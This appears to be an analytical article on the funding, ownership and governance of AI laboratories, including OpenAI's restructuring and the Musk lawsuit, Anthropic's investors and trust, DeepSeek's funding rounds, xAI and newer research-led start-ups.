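Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. That is hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's tax return, which shows net assets of $2.2 million at the end of 2018, after spending of $51.5 million that year. Altman was probably counting gifts or investments he expected but had not yet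 received.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. Investors and staff could earn a return up to a fixed limit, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled the company, and its board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, about seven and a half times what donors gave in six years. In December 2018 Altman was already working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

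Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit almost stopped once investors could buy in, falling from $2.7 million in 2020 to $3,066 in 2021. The nonprofit's spending had already fallen sharply in 2019, because the new capped-profit company took over most of the payroll. In its 2020 tax return, the nonprofit still described OpenAI's goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and explained on the next page that it pursued this goal through its control of the capped-profit company.

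### Cost or ownership

OpenAI says the cost of computing left it no alternative, but Musk says his co-founders wanted to get rich. He told the jury that they really wanted a for-profit "where they had as much shareholder ownership as possible".

Some of the best evidence for Musk's reading comes from documents that OpenAI published. In the email of 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not argued about control because they thought their equity was "good enough". On 6 November, Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning the public benefit corporation. He also wrote that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then create a company three months later. Yet in the same notes he wrote that they needed no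 more than $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not, at that moment, make them move faster.

The notes also contain evidence against it. Brockman ranked a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second among the options, ahead of leaving to start something new. He thought converting to a company without Musk would be "morally bankrupt". Altman had answered Musk's ultimatum by saying he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk had agreed that the nonprofit could not raise enough, so he was later complaining about a change he had once tried to lead, on terms that would have given him most of the shares.

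Cost better explains why OpenAI stopped being only a nonprofit. In 2018 it raised half its target and a third of Brockman's upper estimate, while every plausible rival had the backing of a large company. But the need for investors did not determine who else would own shares. OpenAI could have sold equity to Microsoft while giving its founders little or none, and the founders' interests surely played some part in that decision.

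OpenAI also gave employees shares partly to compete for staff. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only" over pay. As a charity, it had to compete in cash. In 2016 it paid Sutskever $1.9 million, 14% of all the gifts it received that year. The ownership that staff got in 2019 replaced some of that expense, and for the earliest employees it became worth far more than any salary. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

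### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, a year after starting a competing laboratory, xAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use gifts for the purpose donors intended, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping. He sought up to $134 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of both men, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had given the money without conditions.

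After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The cutoff dates varied by claim, from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Jurors concluded that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates.

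The jury found that the claims had been filed too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. On the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, jurors had to answer whether each claim was out of time before they could consider what Altman, Brockman and Microsoft had done. The ruling therefore supports neither reading of 2017, and it doesn't establish how far other charities may go in becoming companies.

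Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He first needed a final judgment, because other parts of the case were still open, and on 19 May he asked the judge to issue one for the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary from some time after 10 August, says that she had not yet ruled and that he had not yet filed an appeal. The remaining claims concern competition law, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals to shut out rivals such as xAI. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims, and in July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. xAI also filed an appeal in July, but in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets.

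### The foundation's stake and a delayed listing

OpenAI restructured again in October 2025. A public benefit corporation now runs the business, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owns part of it. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times the total donated to the nonprofit. The donors own none of that stake, although OpenAI says it offered Musk equity in the capped-profit company more than once and he declined.

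The nonprofit's 2024 tax return showed net assets of only $14 million, presumably because the return didn't include a market value for the nonprofit's control of the company. The foundation makes grants from its new wealth, which depends almost entirely on one business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a coalition of critics, Eyes on OpenAI, wants the foundation to diversify in case AI valuations fall. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has defended the arrangement, saying it ties charitable impact to commercial success.

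A stock-market listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said that it had confidentially filed for one and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It later postponed the plan and stepped up its fundraising from private investors, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. Brockman told a conference on 4 November that he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, but he gave no date and announced no decision. Anthropic had filed for its own listing nine days earlier.

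## Anthropic: a first round from investors worried about AI

Around the start of 2021, a group of researchers and managers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives, saying they wanted to put safety first. They were led by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined their new company, Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million, 54 times what Founders Fund had paid for its first stake in DeepMind.

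### Why the money came so quickly

Unlike Hassabis, who had to ask investors in 2010 to believe in an idea, the Anthropic team could point to results. Its members had worked on GPT-3, a large language model, and on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as developers add computing power and data. Scaling laws gave investors reason to expect that more money would produce a better model.

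The founders also already knew AI safety donors, notably through the Amodeis' ties to Open Philanthropy and its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. Jaan Tallinn, an AI safety donor who had been a shareholder and director of DeepMind, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder since renamed Polaris Ventures. Anthropic named only two other investors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and James McClave of Infotech, and neither was known mainly for AI safety philanthropy.

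These investors were willing to wait. Dario Amodei said at the time that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", which would have deterred a fund that needed a quick sale or a product.

They also paid a high price. The round valued Anthropic at $461 million, according to Akshita Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Investors got 27% of the company if that figure includes the new money, and 21% if it doesn't. DeepMind's three founders held only 41% of their company after its first round. Anthropic's founders and staff kept roughly three-quarters of theirs, although they had no fortune, because investors already trusted their work.

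In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Hassabis had been another early investor. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the report, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter and doesn't give the size of his stake. If they are right, the head of Google's AI laboratory invested his own money in a competitor that Google later put billions into, and some of his money may have come from Google's purchase of DeepMind. Semafor's *AI industry's tight-knit leadership class reinforced* treats the news as a sign of how few people hold power in the industry. Hassabis has also backed companies founded by his former colleagues Mustafa Suleyman and David Silver, so he may just invest in researchers he rates highly.

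### What happened to FTX's shares

Anthropic had about 40 staff when it announced a second round, of $580 million, in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. The other investors Anthropic named were his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Bankman-Fried was then a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to devote their money and careers to whatever does the most good. FTX's charitable fund also paid for AI safety work.

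FTX supplied $500 million, or 86% of the round. It went bankrupt that November, and its bankruptcy estate had to sell its assets to pay creditors. In early 2024 the court approved a sale of the Anthropic shares after the estate reached a compromise with customers who had objected, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The FTX estate sold its Anthropic stake in two parts, both at $30 a share. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that 24 buyers took the first 29.5 million shares. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 16.6 million of them for $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street bought 3.3 million for $100 million. About two months later the estate sold the remaining 15 million for just over $452 million, according to the crypto news site Bitcoinist. The venture fund G Squared was the largest buyer in the second sale.

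| | At purchase, 2022 | At sale, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 44.5 million | 44.5 million |
| Price per share | about $11.20 | $30 |
| Anthropic's valuation | $3 billion | about $17 billion |
| FTX's percentage | 14% to 17% | 7.8% |
| Value of the stake | $500 million | $1.34 billion |

The purchase price per share is $500 million divided by the number of shares the estate later sold. FTX's initial stake is given as a range because it again depends on whether the $3 billion valuation included the new money. Bitcoinist puts that stake at 8%, but paying $500 million for 8% would imply a valuation of $6.25 billion, more than twice the reported one.

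Anthropic's valuation rose nearly sixfold in two years, but its share price rose only 2.7-fold because it issued new shares. This dilution cut FTX's percentage stake by about half before FTX sold anything. The two venture rounds of 2023 explain only part of the fall, since they alone would have left FTX with 12% to 14%. Shares for staff and the large investments by Amazon and Google probably account for most of the rest.

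The estate made a profit of about $840 million, but it sold early. If later share issues had halved its 7.8% stake again, the remaining 3.9% would have been worth almost $60 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. That is more than forty times what the creditors got.

### Venture funds, Amazon and Google

The investors in Anthropic's first two rounds could not have funded the rounds that followed. In 2023 Spark Capital became the first venture firm to lead an Anthropic round, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. Razavi had pushed for the investment while several other venture firms were more interested in OpenAI.

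| Date | Lead investors | Raised | Valuation | Raised as a share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $124 million | $461 million | 27% |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried | $580 million | $3 billion | 19% |
| 2023 | Spark Capital | $450 million | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Late 2023 | Menlo Ventures | over $750 million | about $18 billion | 4% |
| Early 2025 | Lightspeed | $3.5 billion | over $60 billion | 6% |
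| Late 2025 | Iconiq | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
| Early 2026 | GIC, Coatue | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |

The table, which follows Akshita Singh, leaves out separate deals with the cloud companies. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and Google agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. The combined maximum was more than eight times what Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds.

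Those first two rounds raised $704 million, about 0.5% of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by the end of June 2026. Most of the later money has gone, or will go, on computing. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic has long-term commitments of $900.9 billion and must spend about half of that by 2030. Several of the companies it has promised to pay are also shareholders.

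On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to list on the Nasdaq. The offer price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, and later that day traded at around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At $99 a share, the company was worth about $1.8 trillion. Chipmakers and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Google and Amazon are still the largest strategic shareholders, with more than 5% each, although Google had owned 14% a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*.

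### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the same year that venture funds, Amazon and Google invested. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It is meant to have five members, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, is one of them. The trust holds a special class of shares that carry no claim on profits but let it elect and remove a majority of the board.

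Suppose Amazon wanted Anthropic to cut a slow and expensive safety test. Its shares carry no votes, so it would have to win over the public shareholders, whom the founders' company can outvote. Amazon might win the general vote if some founders agreed with it, but that vote elects only a minority of the directors. The trust chooses the others and doesn't benefit when the share price rises.

The trust has less power over the founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it appoints. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it would have real control of Anthropic only once enough founders had left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather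 than for AI safety. If he is right, the trust protects the founders from investors but gives the public less protection from the founders' decisions.

No voting arrangement can remove the company's need for money either. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the services. Spread evenly, the payments due by 2030 would come to more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's cash in June, plus the proceeds of the listing and the private sale, would cover a little over two years of these payments. The board could therefore afford a pause of several months, but a long one would put the company in serious trouble unless customers kept paying for existing models.

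### Whether safety-minded people should fund a laboratory

According to Philipp Dubach's blog, the founders argued that powerful AI was coming anyway, so people who cared about safety had to be among its leading developers. They also argued that if one laboratory competed on safety, its rivals would have to follow, in a "race to the top". By this reasoning, an investor could reduce the risk by funding a careful laboratory, and might also gain some influence over it.

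Tallinn also invested to keep shares from buyers indifferent to safety, since a company sells only a limited number in each round. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic.

This argument only works if somebody else would have bought the shares. Otherwise, Tallinn and his fellow investors displaced no one and brought another competitor into the race. This is a real possibility because no venture firm led an Anthropic round until 2023, and even then most preferred OpenAI. But the founders' record would probably have attracted somebody in 2021, perhaps at a lower price and on worse terms. The best case for the early investors may be that they gave the founders two years without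 a demanding shareholder, so the founders could still insist on a trust when venture funds and cloud companies arrived.

The displacement didn't last. Bankman-Fried's shares, the largest block in the second round, went to an Abu Dhabi company, a trading firm and hedge funds, none of which had any evident interest in AI safety. The arrangements that limit Amazon's influence also limit Tallinn's, so a safety-minded shareholder can now try to persuade the founders but cannot outvote them.

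Tallinn thinks the strategy was bound to fail. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed" because people in the industry who worried in private would avoid any public step that addressed the problem. In 2026 he told the podcast Manifold that he feared AI might come to build its own infrastructure and no longer need humans.

Critics also argue that the money sped up the race. Anthropic began as a research group that didn't expect to have a product for a while, and in the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33 billion from customers. Its coding tool helped it pull ahead of OpenAI, which must have pushed OpenAI to respond. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. These facts are hard to square with the idea that Anthropic slows other laboratories down by example. But they don't show how fast OpenAI and Google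 would have gone without Anthropic, and the two were already competing before it existed.

Amodei promised at the listing to take as long as necessary to make sure models are safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that competitive pressure would be hard to resist without accountability mechanisms for the whole industry (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Anthropic seems partly to agree, since by Mowshowitz's account it will slow down only if its rivals do too.

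The other objection is that people who might be expected to criticise Anthropic, or to pay others to do it, got richer as it grew. Moskovitz invested in its first round, and his fortune is still the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky has moved to Anthropic, where he led the 2026 revision of its safety policy. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She has a grievance, and a funder could reject a campaign for a pause because it thought the campaign would fail. Transformer, which reported the accusation, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.

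An investor can remove this kind of conflict by selling, but may give up large gains. Ian Hogarth, another early shareholder in Anthropic, sold his shares and missed out on at least $10 million, according to *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026).

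## Laboratories started on a founder's fortune or on a research reputation

Anthropic's founders had published results and knew wealthy donors who cared about AI safety. Other founders have started laboratories without that network. Some raised $1 billion or more on their research reputations, before they had a product, and a few paid from a business they already owned. The clearest example of a founder who did the latter is Liang Wenfeng, who built the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek out of his hedge fund. Elon Musk was richer than Liang, but his laboratory, xAI, took outside money much sooner.

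### A hedge fund's computers

High-Flyer is a quantitative hedge fund, meaning that it uses computer models to choose its trades. Liang founded it in 2015 with two university classmates, and by 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan, then about $15 billion. Such funds earn their money from client fees, usually a small percentage of the money they manage plus a share of the profits. A 1% fee on 100 billion yuan would bring in 1 billion yuan a year.

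Liang spent a good deal of High-Flyer's income on GPUs. He gave the details in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview by 于 (2023) for the Chinese business publication Waves. The fund had about 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Its first large computer, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II followed in 2021 with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million), more than donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit in six years.

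Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that he built the clusters mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared them to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play. An investor might not have accepted that reason. A business partner told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2025) that Liang was a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who couldn't explain his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner said. Because Liang ran the fund, he could go ahead anyway. He also bought the chips in 2021, before the United States began to restrict their export to China, and he could not easily have bought them for the same sum two years later.

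High-Flyer already had most of what DeepSeek needed when Liang set it up in 2023. High-Flyer lent it staff, and DeepSeek hired mainly new graduates and people one or two years out of university. 于 estimated that a company needed about 50 million yuan to start building large models and 10 million for each training run. Both sums are small compared with the 1 billion yuan High-Flyer had spent on Firefly II. Liang said High-Flyer's research budget would cover the work, and that the fund could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

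### Liang changes his mind about investors

Liang told 于 that he had talked to possible funders at the beginning, but that venture capital firms needed to sell their shares eventually and wanted products as soon as possible, which did not suit a company that put research first. DeepSeek's independence therefore began partly because investors and Liang wanted different things. It became a policy later, when investors were keen. DeepSeek turned down leading Chinese venture firms and technology companies, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly seeks outside funding for the first time*.

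In a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated, Liang said he had no short-term plans to raise money. He said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He added that more investment did not mean more innovation, or the big companies would already have a monopoly on it.

In April 2026 DeepSeek was in talks to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By then rivals had hired away some of its best researchers, including Luo Fuli, who went to the electronics company Xiaomi, and Guo Daya, who went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Liang opened the round so he could offer staff shares, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). Shares in a company with one dominant owner and no outside investors are hard to value, and a funding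 round gives them a price. OpenAI had also struggled to keep people when it could pay them only in cash.

The original plan fits that explanation well, since it would have sold only about 3% of the company for $300 million. But the round that closed in June raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), far more than was needed to put a price on employees' shares. Liang had told investors in May that computing power was his biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He probably opened the round to keep researchers, and it probably grew because of the cost of computing.

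### Terms that few founders could get

Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself at a post-money valuation of about 400 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The internet company Tencent was considering investing about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

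The outside investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, which holds the DeepSeek shares. They have no voting rights and must keep their stakes for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). The exception is China's state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek, has voting rights and is free to sell. Reuters reported these terms but could not verify them independently, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

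Liang also required investors to promise not to poach his staff, not to let other AI companies they owned do so, and not to encourage his staff to leave and start companies. The minimum investment was at first 5 billion yuan and later 1.5 billion, according to an account of the investor meeting published in The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works.

Jiang's source said that Liang's own contribution would ensure he still steered the company, but it seems to have mattered less than the terms. His 20 billion yuan bought 5% of a company valued at 400 billion, and he held 81.65% afterwards. Outsiders together bought only about 7.5%, and if they had also supplied Liang's 20 billion, he would still have held about 77%.

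A second round started within weeks. In July a transcript of Liang's May meeting with investors spread online, and DeepSeek told some would-be backers that the deal was on hold, partly because the leak had annoyed Liang (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). It was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at the time. The round closed in the autumn, having raised 105.5 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, about $90 billion, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, a Chinese-language news report based on company registry data.

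Most of the new investors have no votes either. They had almost no room to negotiate the terms and received little information about the company. Some state-owned investors stayed out because of the structure, though state money made up more than a fifth of the total. Liang's stake fell to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Registry data show that DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 21.1%, which alone would dilute his earlier 81.65% stake to 67.4%, so Liang seems neither to have sold shares nor to have bought more.

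### What changed at DeepSeek

The leaked transcript is the best record of what Liang promised investors. Bloomberg could not verify it, but an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed it to Chinese newspaper reporters (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Liang said that a full turn to commercial work was still very far off and that he would keep releasing DeepSeek's models with open weights, so that anyone could download and run them.

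He also explained why open release costs DeepSeek little. The company charges customers to use its models on its own computers, at a price that recovers the cost of the equipment in ten months. Liang said this amounts to a sixfold return, which would fit equipment that lasts five years. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, another company could run the same open model twenty times less efficiently and still undercut it, but at six times its costs, that company would lose money.

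The pricing rule is better evidence of Liang's freedom than the open models are. He told investors that doubling the price would hardly reduce how much customers used, so by his account it would nearly double DeepSeek's revenue from them. Most shareholders with votes would have asked him to do that. Open release doesn't require a rich owner, since Zhipu AI, a listed Chinese rival with outside shareholders, also releases open models, although Liang told the investors that Zhipu seemed to have been forced into it.

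DeepSeek kept its promise on openness after it received the funding. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash under a licence that allows commercial use and cut its prices again, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). It later published the code it uses to run the model on Huawei chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

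Its attitude to products did change. In May Liang said that a few people could maintain the service that sells access to its models, without salespeople or even customer support, according to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). By September the team behind DeepSeek Harness, the company's software for AI agents, was advertising about 150 engineering jobs and looking for product managers and designers, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*. Tencent, the largest outside investor in the first round, built the new model into two of its own products on the day of the launch. This is weak evidence of an investor's influence, since any software company might have wanted the same partnership, but Tencent gained early use of the technology as well as shares.

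In November DeepSeek limited how long free users could talk to its chatbot and how much they could use it each day, to keep computing power for paying customers. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* attributes this to a shortage of chips and data centres. It also says that the largest part of the new money will go to DeepSeek's own gigawatt-scale data centres, and that the company plans to design a chip.

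The two rounds raised about 155 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, more than 150 times what Firefly II had cost five years earlier. High-Flyer could fund DeepSeek's work to reach the frontier, but it could hardly have provided that much money. The total is still about a sixth of what Anthropic had raised by the middle of the year.

Liang gave investors two different answers on whether money was holding DeepSeek back. Asked about hand-labelled training data, he said DeepSeek did not have enough capital for good labelling on the American scale. A few minutes later he said the bottleneck was time and had little to do with capital. He may have meant that money mattered earlier but that DeepSeek couldn't now spend it any faster. Both statements come from The Low Down's translation of an unofficial transcript.

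Investors may also have less influence on DeepSeek than the government has through the supply of chips. DeepSeek delayed its V4 model several times before the state fund owned any shares, partly so that engineers could make it work on Huawei's chips. Liang told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

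According to the same analysis, nobody raised the dangers of AGI in the four-hour meeting. Money without conditions left Liang free to work on what interested him, and safety does not seem to have been a high priority. DeepSeek's researchers have similar freedom. Management tries to keep assigned work below half of their time, and they can spend the rest on their own projects if computing power is available.

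### xAI: the founder's companies and everybody else's money

Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board. He was one of the richest people in the world, but most of the funding xAI announced came from other investors.

| Date announced | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion | Equity |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | Equity |
| July 2025 | $10 billion | Half equity, half debt |
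| January 2026 | $20 billion | Equity |

xAI has raised a total of $42 billion, of which $5 billion was borrowed. The investors included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, the fund manager Fidelity, Gulf investors and Nvidia, which makes the chips xAI buys. SpaceX reportedly invested $2 billion in 2025, and Tesla agreed to invest the same amount in January 2026, so the two Musk companies account for about a tenth of the total. xAI did not say how much cash came from Musk personally. Press reports in late 2025 described a plan for a separate company to borrow up to $12.5 billion, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, which would keep the debt off xAI's books.

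Musk contributed more than cash. In March 2025 he merged xAI with X, his social network, in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after its debts. The merger gave xAI text to train on and hundreds of millions of potential users for its chatbot, Grok, but also X's debts.

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, again with shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, which gave xAI's shareholders a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both companies, and no independent bidder tested the price. The purchase gave xAI, which was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month in 2025, access to SpaceX's income from rocket launches and satellite internet. DeepMind's founders had got the same kind of financial security from Google, but they had to give up control of their company, while Musk kept control of xAI.

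While testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk told the company's lawyer, William Savitt, that operating an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk". When Savitt asked whether xAI had that risk, Musk said yes, according to Bloomberg Government. He said he did not oppose for-profit AI companies, only the conversion of a nonprofit into one.

The admission did little harm to Musk's case, because the case depended on the idea that the profit motive had damaged OpenAI. It is still notable from the head of a competing laboratory, especially since xAI once had weak protection against that risk. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, the month it announced the first round in the table.

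### A billion dollars on a name

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024. A month later he started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said the company would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and that their business model kept the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". In September 2024 the company, which had about ten employees, raised $1 billion.

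Four of these companies are set out below. The valuation of Safe Superintelligence comes from press reports.

| Laboratory | Lead founder's previous post | First large round | Valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | $1 billion, 2024 | $5 billion | about 20% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, chief technology officer, OpenAI | $2 billion, 2025 | $12 billion | about 17% |
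| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist, Meta | $1.03 billion, 2026 | $3.5 billion pre-money | about 23% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, reinforcement learning lead, Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion, 2026 | $5.1 billion | about 22% |

DeepMind's founders sold nearly half their company for a few million dollars in 2010, while these founders raised hundreds of times as much for about a fifth of theirs. They were well-known researchers, but Hassabis was also well known in a smaller circle. Investors had also seen what OpenAI and Anthropic became, and they didn't want to miss the next such company.

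All four founders came from senior posts at laboratories that could already afford large-scale experiments. Silver led the research behind AlphaGo, and Ineffable is meant to develop systems that learn from their own experience rather than from human text. LeCun had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so AMI Labs works on models that learn how the physical world behaves. Neither company's plan offered a clear prospect of early revenue.

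According to press reports, Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines Lab counted for one more than all the other directors' votes together, and the founding team's shares carried 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. Andreessen Horowitz led the round on these unusual terms. The other three companies have said little in public about votes, so Sutskever's control of Safe Superintelligence is easier to judge from how he used it.

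### After the first round

Safe Superintelligence raised another $2 billion in 2025, still without a released product, at a valuation of $32 billion, more than six times the earlier one. Meta then offered to buy the company. Sutskever refused, although a sale at that price would have made the first investors a large profit in less than a year. But Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever replaced him.

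Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025, three months after the funding round. Tinker lets developers adapt open models without managing the computers themselves. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta the same month. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with another senior researcher. Murati had enough votes to stop investors from removing her, but this did not prevent her colleagues from leaving. When a company's valuation rests on a few researchers, its investors lose part of what they paid for each time one leaves.

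A larger firm can sometimes hire a laboratory's staff and license its models without buying its shares. Inflection AI, which the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection continued under new managers with a different business.

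xAI lost founders as well. By the middle of February 2026 six of the twelve people who started it, including Musk in the twelve, had gone. DeepSeek had more trouble with rivals' offers than with investors before 2026. Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was the one point on which he could not give way, and 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that the funding round had already helped with this. His ban on poaching by investors goes further than anything the other founders are known to have obtained, though it doesn't bind ByteDance or Xiaomi unless they invest.

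### How much freedom own money buys

DeepSeek looks like good evidence that a founder with his own money can publish his work and ignore product deadlines, but xAI is evidence that such a founder may not want to. xAI released Grok to paying subscribers of X in November 2023, only months after the company's launch. Musk made some models public, but xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 only in August 2025, after newer versions had replaced it. Liang has said that DeepSeek will not release a weaker version while keeping a stronger one for itself.

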